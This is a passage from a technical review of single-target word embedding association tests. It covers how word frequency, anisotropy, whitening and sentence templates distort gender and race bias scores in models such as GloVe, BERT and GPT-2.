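For comparisons within one model, the association difference is more useful than the score because it doesn't depend on the variation within lists. For comparisons between models, dividing the association difference by the length of g gives the cosine between the target and g. The cosine lies between −1 and 1 in every model, although anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions, still affects which values are unusual. Another option is to use a word's percentile within its own vocabulary, but this hides any shift that affects all words.

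### Attribute words that differ in frequency

In Wikipedia, "he" appears more than three times as often as "she". This matters because cosines depend on how common a word is, as well as on the words that appear near it.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* gives a theoretical reason. In GloVe and in the skip-gram version of word2vec, the dot product of two word vectors reflects how often the words occur together. Suppose a target is equally related to two attribute words, so that both dot products are 6. If the target's vector has length 5 and the attribute vectors have lengths 4 and 3, the cosines are 6/20 = 0.30 and 6/15 = 0.40. The target looks closer to the second word only because that word's vector is shorter. Earlier research found that the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the log of the word's frequency. An unbiased target therefore has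 equal cosines only if the two attribute words are equally common. The proof assumes that the embedding reproduces the co-occurrence statistics perfectly, which no real embedding does.

The paper suggests that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because each word has a counterpart of roughly equal frequency. However, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reports counts for the standard lists from the 2021 English Wikipedia that don't support the claim of roughly equal frequency.

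| Female word | Occurrences | Male word | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 3,518,000 | he | 11,815,000 |
| her | 3,720,000 | him | 1,812,000 |
| hers | 5,706 | his | 9,603,000 |
| daughter | 294,000 | son | 542,000 |
| woman | 237,000 | man | 444,000 |
| sister | 180,000 | brother | 288,000 |
| female | 282,000 | male | 181,000 |
| girl | 142,000 | boy | 124,000 |

The male words are about three times as common overall, and "his" is nearly 1,700 times as common as "hers".

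Valentini and colleagues tested whether this imbalance affects the scores of other words. They calculated unstandardised association differences for all words in two ready-made embeddings and grouped the words by frequency. In GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the 100 most frequent words shifted strongly towards male.

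To test whether common words lean male because they occur in more masculine contexts, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context. They trained new embeddings on each of five shuffled versions and averaged the results. No word in the shuffled text has any meaningful link with gender, yet the male lean still grew with frequency in both GloVe and word2vec. The effect was large for words with at least about 10,000 occurrences, roughly 12,000 of the 222,000 words in the vocabulary. The effect size here is a frequency group's average lean divided by the standard deviation across its words, so a large effect means that the words leaned male consistently, not necessarily far. In GloVe, rare words leaned female on average.

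This is strong evidence that frequency alone can produce the pattern, though it doesn't show that frequency explains all of the male lean in ordinary text, where context also shapes the vectors. Dividing by the standard deviation, as SC-WEAT does, can't correct the problem because it never changes the sign of a difference.

The finding complicates some results from newer models. In the BGE model, 86% of the 100 most frequent words leaned male, compared with 54% of the 100,000 most frequent. Chuthamsatid and colleagues take this as a sign that models are less biased over a broader selection of words. Word frequency is at least as plausible an explanation, but nobody has repeated the shuffling experiment on these models, and OpenAI's model doesn't show the same trend.

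Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the lists for frequency. Without the pronouns, the words in each of the table's five remaining pairs differ in frequency by no more than a factor of two. But with five words per list instead of eight, a score must reach about 1.26 rather than 0.99 for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Researchers can also keep the full lists and compare each target with other words of similar frequency, so that a common word counts as male only if it leans more male than common words usually do.

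Some other measures don't use cosines, and some don't use embeddings at all. Valentini and colleagues favour the co-occurrence ratio, which showed a slight male skew in the shuffled text but no clear trend with frequency. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proposes the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the dot product of the target with a direction derived from the differences between paired words, without dividing by the target's length. By this measure, skip-gram embeddings exaggerate the gender of stereotyped words such as "nurse" but don't make most words more gendered than they are in the text. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, object that it is unclear how far a vector's length affects fairness in practice. Programs that group documents or search for similar texts often use cosines directly,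 so a bias in the cosines can matter there, whatever its origin.

### Rare names and unpleasant words

Word frequency can also distort measured valence, which is a problem for research on race. Positive words are more common in ordinary language than negative ones. If an embedding places words of similar frequency near each other, a rare name will end up closer to the unpleasant words even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it.

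van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found this in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all areas, then continued the training separately for each area with 500,000 of its own tweets. In each resulting embedding, they applied the four-list test, without standardising, to Black and White names and pleasant and unpleasant words. They repeated the process five times and averaged the results. Finally, they compared each area's score with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation.

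The table gives the standardised regression coefficients, which in the first row are ordinary correlations. Asterisks mark coefficients significant at the 0.05 level. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Controlling for | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
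| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five relationships remain significant with the controls in the second row, but none does once the analysis accounts for how often Black names appear relative to White ones. The negative signs fit an explanation based on name frequency. Tweets from areas with more racial resentment showed less anti-Black bias. That would be surprising if the test measured prejudice, but less so if it mostly measures how rare Black names are, since they are rarest where few Black people live.

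Van Loon and colleagues call the bias a complete methodological artefact, which is slightly more than their figures support. A non-significant coefficient may not be zero, and the segregation coefficient is −0.12 with each of the three sets of controls. Their case is much stronger for implicit bias, where the coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.06.

An SC-WEAT of valence has the same weakness because it also compares a name's cosine similarity to pleasant words with its similarity to unpleasant words. Van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring the frequency of the names and controlling for it, or using embeddings designed to ignore frequency. A researcher can also match names by frequency, comparing each Black name only with White names that are about equally common in the same text.

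### More than two groups

SC-WEAT compares a target word's associations with two attribute sets, but many questions involve more than two. Researchers usually test every pair of sets, which gives three scores per target for three sets and ten for five. Some have looked for a single score instead.

The simplest measure is the Mean Average Cosine Similarity, which Schröder and colleagues discuss in their 2021 paper. Despite its name, it averages the cosine distances (one minus the cosine) between the targets and all the groups. Because it doesn't compare the groups with each other, it can't detect whether a target is closer to one group than another. A target at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 from three groups gets the same result as one at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

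*Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* (Gray, Milanova and Wu, 2024) introduced a more elaborate method, SD-WEAT. It pools all the attribute words, draws four at random, divides them into two pairs and calculates the four-list effect size with the original target sets. It repeats this 100 times and takes the standard deviation of the effect sizes, which is high if the attribute words differ strongly in their relation to the targets. The researcher doesn't need to assign attribute words to groups, so the pool can include words from any number of groups.

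The drawback of SD-WEAT is that a high value doesn't indicate which group the targets favour. Any draw is as likely as the same draw with the two attribute sets swapped, which reverses the sign of the effect size. The effect sizes therefore average about zero, and only their spread is informative.

On the ten tests from 2017, SD-WEAT correlated at 0.79 with the ordinary effect size in GloVe. Gray and colleagues also consider it more stable. For the same European American and African American names, the ordinary effect size was 1.50 with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words but 1.28 with eight of each, while the SD-WEAT values were 0.96 and 0.98. One pair of tests is weak evidence, and some of the stability may come from SD-WEAT measuring something less specific. With eight male and eight female words in the pool, only about 14% of draws compare two female words with two male words. The rest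 mix the genders or compare words of one gender with each other, so SD-WEAT reflects differences between "she" and "daughter" as well as between "she" and "he".

Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, pooled twelve words for Black, Hispanic and White people and used SD-WEAT to test them against two sets of medical conditions, one mostly affecting men and the other mostly women. They intended this as a control because the conditions have no stereotypical link with ethnicity. BERT, a widely used language model, had a significant score of 0.70 (p < 0.001), although none of the ordinary tests on pairs of ethnic groups was significant. Gray and Wu conclude that BERT may not have understood the terms. It seems at least as likely that SD-WEAT measured differences between individual words that were unrelated to the groups. They acknowledge that finding the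 source of a bias may require testing pairs of groups.

SD-WEAT scores are also hard to compare with one another because the method measures significance against random dictionary words, and this baseline varies. A score of 0.555 for BERT on one set of conditions had a p-value below 0.001, while a score of 0.556 for GloVe on another had a p-value of 0.998.

SD-WEAT can't be adapted to a single target. For any four cosines that aren't all equal, the SC-WEAT scores from all possible divisions into two pairs have a mean of zero and a mean square of 4/3. Every target would therefore get the same result, √(4/3) or about 1.15, apart from sampling error. The four-list version avoids this problem because it divides by the spread across targets, which changes from draw to draw.

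For one target and several groups, a better measure is the share of the variance in the cosines that comes from differences between the lists. It can be calculated for any number of lists. Suppose a target's cosines average 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with three lists of ten words, and the variance within each list is 0.0008. The variance between the averages is 0.0017, so differences between the lists account for 68% of the total variance, compared with about 7% expected by chance. This share also doesn't show which list the target is closest to, but the three averages do, and they can be reported in the same row of a table.

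## How the shape of the embedding space changes the score

SC-WEAT compares a target's cosines with one another, so its effect size depends on their relative positions, not their absolute values. Some geometric differences between embeddings therefore leave the score unchanged, including one that pushes nearly every cosine towards 1. Others change the score and can reverse its sign.

### Shifting and rescaling the cosines

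Suppose every cosine c becomes αc + β, where α is a positive number. Both list averages gain β, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the association difference Δ becomes αΔ. The inclusive standard deviation σ measures distances from the overall average, so it also ignores β and becomes ασ. The score stays the same:

$$ES = \frac{\alpha\Delta}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

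The table applies this to the worked example, dividing by N.

| Change to every cosine | Average with A | Average with B | Association difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.74 |
| Add 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 1.74 |
| Subtract 0.5 | −0.200 | −0.300 | 0.100 | 1.74 |
| Multiply by 0.01, then add 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.001 | 1.74 |

In the last row, a difference of 0.001 scores as high as a difference of 0.1. This can happen with lists of any length, unlike in the single-word examples from *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. Cohen's d, the point-biserial correlation and the permutation p-value don't change either, so a reader couldn't tell from any of them that the difference is tiny.

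The score also can't distinguish a target that is unusually close to A from one that is unusually far from B. Suppose unrelated words in some embedding typically have a cosine of 0.20. A target whose cosines average 0.30 with A and 0.20 with B is unusually close to A, while one with averages of 0.20 and 0.10 is unusually far from B. If the two targets' cosines vary equally within each list, both get the same score. Telling them apart requires the two averages and the typical cosine between unrelated words.

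### Three levels of detail

The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), which Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe introduced in 2024, reports average cosines along with the effect sizes. Level 1 is the ordinary four-list WEAT. Level 2 gives each of the two target lists its own effect size. Level 3 gives the average and standard deviation of the cosines between each target list and each attribute list.

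Level 2 generalises SC-WEAT to a list of targets T. It first averages the cosines of all the targets with each attribute word x, and then treats these averages like the cosines of a single target:

$$u(T, x) = \operatorname{mean}_{t \in T} \cos(\vec{t}, \vec{x}) \qquad\qquad ES(T, A, B) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} u(T, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} u(T, b)}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{x \in A \cup B} u(T, x)}$$

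If T contains only one word, this is exactly the SC-WEAT score. For longer lists, it differs from the average of the targets' SC-WEAT scores, which PsychWordVec reports, because averaging the cosines first cancels some of the variation within each attribute list. A list can therefore score higher than any of its targets. For example, a second target could have the same averages as the target in the worked example, but with its high and low cosines on the opposite words. Each target scores 1.74, but their averaged cosines are exactly 0.30 with every A word and 0.20 with every B word, so Level 2 gives 2.

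The names of young and old people in GloVe show why the extra levels are useful. With eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, the Level 1 effect size is 1.21, from which a reader could easily conclude that young people's names are pleasant and old people's names are unpleasant.

| Targets | Level 2 effect size | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|---|
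| Young people's names | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Old people's names | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Both lists of names are significantly more associated with the pleasant words. Level 3 also shows that the old names are not very close to either attribute list, and that their association difference is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the young names. Most of that gap disappears in the two Level 2 scores because the old names' smaller difference is divided by a smaller standard deviation.

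Level 3 also checks for anisotropy, or crowding of the vectors. In the smallest GPT-2 language model (124 million parameters), every average cosine in the ten standard tests is between 0.97 and 0.99. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the averages range from 0.18 to 0.49. In the smaller model, insects still have a significant Level 2 score of −0.54, towards unpleasant words, although both of their average cosines round to 0.99. For mental and physical diseases with words for "temporary" and "permanent", the Level 1 effect size is −1.20 in the smaller model and 1.52 in XL. ML-EAT makes such spaces easy to spot, but it doesn't correct the scores or set a cut-off for when an average cosine is too high.

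### Why crowding matters

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured anisotropy by drawing 2,000 vectors at random from each of seven models and averaging the cosines between them. The average was 0.059 in word2vec and 0.997 in GPT-2, where almost any two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

These figures depend on what researchers sample. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared individual words in Wikipedia articles and got 0.885 for GPT-2's final layer. They found no layer above 0.51 for BERT. Ono and colleagues report 0.821 for BERT but appear to have sampled whole sentences, which may explain part of the gap. Averaging many word vectors keeps what the words have in common and loses much of what distinguishes them. In *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), for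 example, averaged word vectors for job descriptions shared a common vector that accounted for over 90% of their length.

A high average cosine does no harm to SC-WEAT by itself. Suppose all the vectors in an embedding have length L, and we give each one an extra dimension with the same value, k. The dot product of any two vectors rises by k², and the squared length of each rises from L² to L² + k², so a cosine c becomes

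$$c' = \frac{L^2 c + k^2}{L^2 + k^2}$$

This only rescales and shifts the cosines, so no SC-WEAT score changes. If k² is 99 times L², each cosine c becomes 0.01c + 0.99, as in the last row of the first table. The cosine between unrelated words rises from 0 to 0.99.

In real models, unlike in this simple case, the dominant dimensions vary from word to word. Timkey and van Schijndel split each cosine into each dimension's contribution. In GPT-2's final layer, three of the 768 dimensions supplied 97% of the average cosine between random words. Cosines computed without those three explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines, so the three dimensions also strongly affected which pairs of words were more similar than others. In BERT's eleventh layer, removing a single dimension reduced the variance explained to 5%. In word2vec and GloVe, it stayed at 95% or more after three dimensions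 were removed.

An SC-WEAT score from the late layers of such a model may therefore depend mostly on a few of what Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions. They found that these dimensions correlate strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation, and that the dimensions that contribute most to cosine similarity are not the ones that most affect the model's predictions. If the other dimensions put a target 0.001 closer to A, but one rogue dimension puts it 0.002 closer to B, the score will have the wrong sign.

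### Whitening, step by step

Ono and colleagues propose transforming the vectors with Zero-phase Component Analysis (ZCA) whitening before calculating any cosines. This correction moves the vectors' average to zero and gives them the same variance in every direction.

The procedure starts with a reference sample of up to 100,000 vectors. For word2vec and GloVe, these are the vectors of vocabulary words. For the other models, they come from sentences in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researcher calculates the sample's average vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together.

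Next, the researcher factors the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space, and Λ lists the variance of the sample along each. In an anisotropic model, the first few variances are far larger than the rest.

The researcher then transforms the vector x of every target and attribute word:

$$z = U \Lambda^{-1/2} U^{\mathsf{T}} (x - \mu)$$

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average vector, expresses the result in the new directions, divides by the standard deviation along each direction and converts back to the original dimensions. Ono and colleagues add 0.001 to every variance before dividing, so that the formula never divides by a number close to zero. The last step is to run the association test on the new vectors.

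Suppose an embedding has two dimensions that vary independently. The first has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the second an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Two words at (15, 0.5) and (15, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.998. Subtracting the average gives (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviations then gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. The words are two standard deviations apart in the second dimension, but the larger values in the first dimension had kept the cosine close to 1.

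Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it moves the vectors less than any other transformation that equalises the variances. This choice does not affect the result of an association test, because the alternatives differ from ZCA only by a rotation or reflection of the whole space, which leaves every cosine the same.

### Seventy tests before and after whitening

Ono and colleagues tested whitening on the four-list WEAT rather than SC-WEAT. They ran the ten standard tests from 2017 on seven models (70 combinations) and counted how many crossed the 0.05 significance threshold in either direction. The SimCSE models in the table are versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a later relative of BERT) with extra training that spreads the vectors out.

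| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Average cosine after whitening | Tests that changed significance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 5 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 3 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 4 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 1 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 3 |

Of the 22 combinations that changed status, 12 lost significance (8 of them in tests of race) and 10 gained it. RoBERTa had only one change despite its severe anisotropy, while word2vec, the least anisotropic model, had three. This is less surprising given that a uniform shift of the cosines does not affect the scores. The count is also crude, since a small change near the significance threshold counts as much as a large one.

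Six of GPT-2's ten effect sizes changed sign after whitening. Two race tests went from 0.94 and 0.91 to −0.33 and −0.27. The effect size for maths and arts with male and female words went from −0.58 to 0.69, though neither figure was significant. For instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words, it went from −0.87 to 1.05. Ono and colleagues classify this last change as an association that emerged after whitening, because their one-sided test gave the original result a p-value of 0.9993. A two-sided test would have found a significant association in the opposite direction, so whitening reversed an existing association.

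It is harder to show that the whitened results are more accurate. The best evidence for GPT-2 comes from a standard set of 353 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Whitening raised the rank correlation between these ratings and GPT-2's cosines from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, so there is little reason to prefer that model's whitened results, even though three of its tests lost significance.

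Ono and colleagues also argue that people reliably find flowers and musical instruments more pleasant than insects and weapons, so a model that lacks these associations before whitening probably has a distorted space. By the same standard, whitening made SimCSE-RoBERTa worse, because its effect size for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15. People show racial associations on the IAT as well, so the loss of significance in the race tests isn't clearly a correction either. Ono and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting results from before and after whitening.

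They acknowledge that a different reference corpus might give different results, that they did not vary the 0.001 added to the variances, and that seven models may not represent the rest. They also did not check whether whitened scores match people's implicit associations or predict a model's behaviour better. For five of the models, they estimated the average and variances from sentences but applied them to word vectors, each averaged over up to 20 sentences. This may be another weakness, because centring the sentences does not guarantee that the words are centred too.

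Whitening would change SC-WEAT scores because it changes the cosines used to compute them, but the 70 results don't show how often or in which direction.

### A correction tested on SC-WEAT

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, tested a different correction on SC-WEAT itself. They used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words to score the valence of 399 words in GPT-2, placing each word after "This is". The scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's ratings of the same words in the model's final layer, where eight of the 768 dimensions made up more than 80% of a vector's length.

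*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) introduced the correction, which subtracts the average vector and then deletes the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Whitening shrinks these directions instead of deleting them. After Wolfe and Caliskan deleted eight directions, the correlation rose to 0.76. This is stronger evidence than a change in significance because the ratings are a standard from outside the model. But the evidence covers only valence, and a correction that recovers the pleasantness of ordinary words may not give the right answer for gender or race.

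The researcher also has to decide how many directions to delete. Mu and Viswanath suggest one for every hundred dimensions, which gives about eight for GPT-2 and three for a 300-dimensional embedding. When Wolfe and Caliskan ran the four-list tests, eight of the ten showed stronger stereotypes after the correction, but some effect sizes, especially those involving names, varied with the number of directions deleted. Most of the results that lost significance under whitening also came from the race tests, which use names, so findings about race in these models depend especially on the choice of correction.

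### A component that most words share

Anisotropy is a further risk for SC-WEAT, though its effect largely cancels in the four-list test. The risk arises because the association difference is the dot product of the target vector, scaled to length one, with g, the direction from the average B word to the average A word.

Let m be the average of all the scaled word vectors in a vocabulary. Each scaled vector ŵ is then m plus a remainder r of its own, and the remainders average zero. The association difference splits in the same way:

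$$\hat{w} \cdot g = m \cdot g + r \cdot g$$

The first term, m · g, is the same for every word, so a negative value pushes the whole vocabulary towards B. If m · g is −0.02 and r · g follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 84% of words will be closer to B. The four-list test subtracts the average for one target list from the average for the other, which removes m · g from its numerator, but SC-WEAT has no second target to cancel it.

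The squared length of m equals the average cosine between random words, so the figures of Ono and colleagues give m a length of about 0.24 in word2vec and 0.998 in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the typical remainder is only about 0.05 long. Mu and Viswanath measured the shared component without scaling the vectors first. The average vector was 38% as long as a typical word vector in the GloVe embedding trained on the 840-billion-token web crawl, and 54% in a skip-gram embedding trained on Wikipedia.

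A long shared component shifts words toward one attribute list only if the two lists contain different amounts of it. If they contain equal amounts, g is at right angles to m and the first term is zero. Word frequency could cause such a difference. Mu and Viswanath found that, after subtracting the average vector, the two directions with the most variance still reflected word frequency. The standard male words are more common than the female ones, so the two lists may well differ along these directions and along m. This would fit the experiment in which Valentini and colleagues shuffled Wikipedia and found that common words were still more strongly associated with the male list.

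The same mechanism could explain why 86% of words leaned male in Microsoft's embedding model. If r · g follows a bell curve, m · g would need to be about 1.1 times the standard deviation of r · g to produce that share. But I inferred this from the algebra, and none of these studies measured m · g for a pair of gender lists.

Centring the vectors would test whether a shared component explains why most words lean male. A researcher would subtract the average vector from every target and attribute vector, rescale the results to length one and calculate the scores again. This requires only the vectors, so it would work even for commercial models whose internals are secret. If the explanation is right, the proportion of male-leaning words should move towards half. If most words still lean male, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. For example, a few strongly female words could balance a large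 number of slightly male ones, and centring would leave that pattern in place.

A balanced result after centring would not prove that the original lean was an artefact. If people write about most subjects in contexts more typical of men, that tendency is also part of the average vector, and centring removes it along with any effect of frequency. Measuring m · g in embeddings trained on shuffled text would show how much of the lean comes from frequency alone.

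## Versions for sentences, images, speech, video and users

An SC-WEAT score needs only vectors, so researchers can compute one for anything a model turns into a vector, such as a sentence, a photograph or a user who wrote a series of posts. Every version compares cosines with two attribute sets and divides the association difference by a standard deviation. The versions differ in what counts as one item, how that item becomes a single vector, and whether the standard deviation is taken over attributes or over targets. The choice of standard deviation can change the score from 1.68 to 10 for the same association differences.

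With GloVe, researchers don't have to make the first two decisions, because the item is a word and the embedding stores one vector for it. Newer models usually produce many vectors for one item, so researchers must choose among them or combine them.

| One item | How it becomes one vector | Standard deviation runs over |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence built from a template (SEAT) | The model's vector for the whole sentence | Target sentences |
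| A word in sentences from Reddit (CEAT) | The word's vector in one random sentence at a time | Target words, within each draw |
| A word in a chosen sentence (VAST) | The word's vector in that sentence | Attribute words |
| A five-second video (SC-VEAT) | The average of 20 frame vectors | Target videos, according to the text |
| The author of a set of posts (POLAR) | A trained vector for an invented word that stands for the author | Attribute words |

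### Sentences that say almost nothing

Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, using the words around it. This means the name "Will" and the verb "will" can have different vectors. It also means that the cosine between "nurse" and "she" is not a single value, but depends on the sentences in which the two words appear.

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word into templates with very little content, such as "This is ___" and "___ is here", which they call semantically bleached. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) then applies the four-list formula, unchanged, to the vectors of whole sentences. "This is Katie" and "Jamel is here" stand in for the names, and "This is evil" for an unpleasant word.

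The seven models that May and colleagues tested build a sentence vector in different ways. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words. InferSent takes the largest value in each dimension across the words. GPT reads from left to right, so only the vector at the last position can reflect the whole sentence, and they used that one. For BERT, they used the vector of a marker added to the start of the text. A difference between two models' scores may therefore come partly from the pooling method, which they list among the choices that later work should revisit.

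The table gives some of their effect sizes for single words and for sentences. Asterisks mark results that remained significant at the 0.01 level after correction for multiple tests.

| Four-list test | GloVe average, words | GloVe average, sentences | ELMo, words | ELMo, sentences | BERT, words | BERT, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, valence | 1.50* | 1.56* | −0.03 | 0.42* | 0.22 | 0.62* |
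| European and African American names, valence | 1.41* | 0.52* | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 1.81 | 1.74* | −0.45 | −0.38 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Sentences tended to give more significant results than words but smaller effects. Part of the extra significance is probably spurious, because using each name in several templates adds items without adding names, and the permutation test treats "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" as independent evidence.

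Sentence templates can also distort the score of a single target. In the worked example with a score of 1.74, suppose that sharing a template raises the cosine between two sentences by 0.10. If half the sentences in each attribute list share the target's template, both averages rise by 0.05 and the association difference stays at 0.10, but the added variation lowers the score to 1.31. If every A sentence shares the target's template and no B sentence does, a target with no association scores 1.74. Such an imbalance can arise because SEAT's templates have to fit the part of speech ("This is a friend" but "That can kill"), and two attribute lists may contain different numbers of verbs. In the four-list test, the same imbalance affects both target lists, so most of its effect cancels.

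May and colleagues also used templates with more content to test a bind that psychologists have described. Women who clearly succeed in a typically male job seem less likeable than men who do the same, and women whose success is ambiguous seem less competent. One template described a named person as an engineer with superior technical skills. After the correction, only the bleached versions of the competence test gave significant results, so the models that showed the association linked women with incompetence regardless of context.

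Some results made May and colleagues doubt the test itself. The association of maths and arts with gender ought to resemble that of science and arts, and the two tests have equally long lists. Yet with sentences in BERT, the first had a p-value of 0.00001 and the second 0.14. In GPT the p-values were 0.89 and 0.0001. In three tests of race in ELMo, the shortest lists gave the smallest p-value, contrary to what one would expect. May and colleagues concluded that the words on a list may not form a coherent concept for these models, and that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity in them. They warn that SEAT can detect bias but can't show its absence. Later work supports their suspicion about cosine similarity, finding that a few rogue dimensions dominate it in models of this kind.

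### Sampling contexts from real text

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from Guo and Caliskan's *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020), uses ordinary sentences instead of specially designed neutral ones and measures how much the result varies across them. The sentences come from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014.

Four lists of five words, with only two sentences for each word, already give 2²⁰ combinations of vectors, or about a million, so CEAT samples combinations at random. In each draw, it takes every word's vector from one randomly chosen sentence containing that word, then calculates the ordinary four-list effect size. If a model splits a word into pieces, CEAT uses the vector of the last piece. Guo and Caliskan made 10,000 draws for each test.

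To summarise the draws they borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the set of methods researchers use to combine separate studies. It treats each draw as a study whose true effect may differ from the others. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

$$CES = \frac{\sum_i v_i \, ES_i}{\sum_i v_i} \qquad\qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Here V_i is the sampling variance of the effect size in draw i, and σ²_between is the variance of the true effects across draws. Draws with less precise effect sizes get less weight.

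The same word lists can produce effect sizes with opposite signs in different models. For one test about Mexican American women and European American men, the combined effect size was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2. Across all the tests, ELMo showed the most bias, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan found that some effect sizes from earlier research with templates were single points in CEAT's wide distributions, which is a good reason not to rely on one template.

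Every combined effect size in the study was significant, but with enough draws even a very small effect will be. The standard error of the combined effect is 1/√(Σv_i), which shrinks as the number of draws grows. If V_i and σ²_between add up to 0.25, then 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.005, and a mean effect of 0.01 is significant. The draws all reuse the same words, so they are not equivalent to 10,000 independent studies. They establish the average effect over Reddit contexts for these particular words, but not whether other words would give a similar result.

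A single-target version would be easy to build. For "nurse", a program would draw one sentence containing "nurse" and one containing each gendered word, calculate the SC-WEAT score, and repeat. The spread of the scores would show how much the result depends on context, and the ordinary permutation test within each draw would show how much it depends on the choice of gendered words.

Guo and Caliskan used the single-target score on GloVe embeddings to choose attribute words for their new tests. They scored each candidate word with names of African American women as one attribute set and names from another group as the other, and counted words above a threshold as associated with African American women. They then used a second procedure to remove words that also scored highly for race alone or gender alone, to keep only the stereotypes specific to the combination of race and gender.

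Guo and Caliskan tested the first procedure on 98 words and report an accuracy of 81.6% for African American women and 82.7% for Mexican American women, compared with 14.3% and 13.3% for random identification. These baselines match 14 and 13 words out of 98, which is presumably how many words belong to each group. If so, a program that rejected every word would have been right 85.7% and 86.7% of the time, more often than the first procedure. The second procedure's accuracies, 84.7% and 65.3%, are also lower than this. Guo and Caliskan also chose the thresholds using the same words on which they measured accuracy. The scores may still be informative, since a program that rejects every word identifies none of a group's words, but the accuracies don't show that they are.

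### Scoring one word in a chosen context

The Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST), by Wolfe and Caliskan, applies SC-WEAT itself to words in context. It uses the sentence as an experimental condition. Each target word appears in one of four kinds of sentence:

- a random one from Reddit
- the bleached "This is" followed by the word
- one that matches the word's valence, such as "It is very pleasant to think of" before a pleasant word
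- one that clashes with it, such as the same opening before an unpleasant word

A program then takes the word's vector from every layer of the model and calculates its cosine similarity with the vectors of the pleasant and unpleasant words from the same layer. These attribute words appear in the same kind of sentence as the target in the first three conditions, but in the clashing condition they appear in sentences that match their own valence.

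Comparing the conditions shows whether a vector represents the word or the sentence around it. If a pleasant word scores as pleasant even after "It is very unpleasant to think of", the vector mainly represents the word. In GPT-2's eighth layer, agreement with human ratings was nearly the same for the clashing, bleached and random sentences, but near the top of the model the clashing sentences lowered it. A researcher who scored "nurse" for gender in a top layer would therefore measure the sentence along with the word.

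GPT-2 stores common words whole but breaks rarer ones into pieces, each with its own vector. VAST compares four ways to get one vector for a split word: the first piece, the last piece, the average of the pieces, or the largest value in each dimension. Using the first piece is risky because GPT-2 computes its vector without seeing the rest of the word. In their experiments on word pieces, Wolfe and Caliskan dropped every attribute word that the model splits and trimmed the lists to 23 words each, so that a weakness in the attribute vectors wouldn't be mistaken for one in the target vectors.

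The bleached condition suits single targets better than SEAT's mixture of templates. Every target and attribute word follows the same two words, so no attribute list can score as closer to the target because they share a template. However, some of the sentences are odd English ("This is happy"), and the condition doesn't show how the score would vary in real sentences.

### Pictures, and models that link pictures with words

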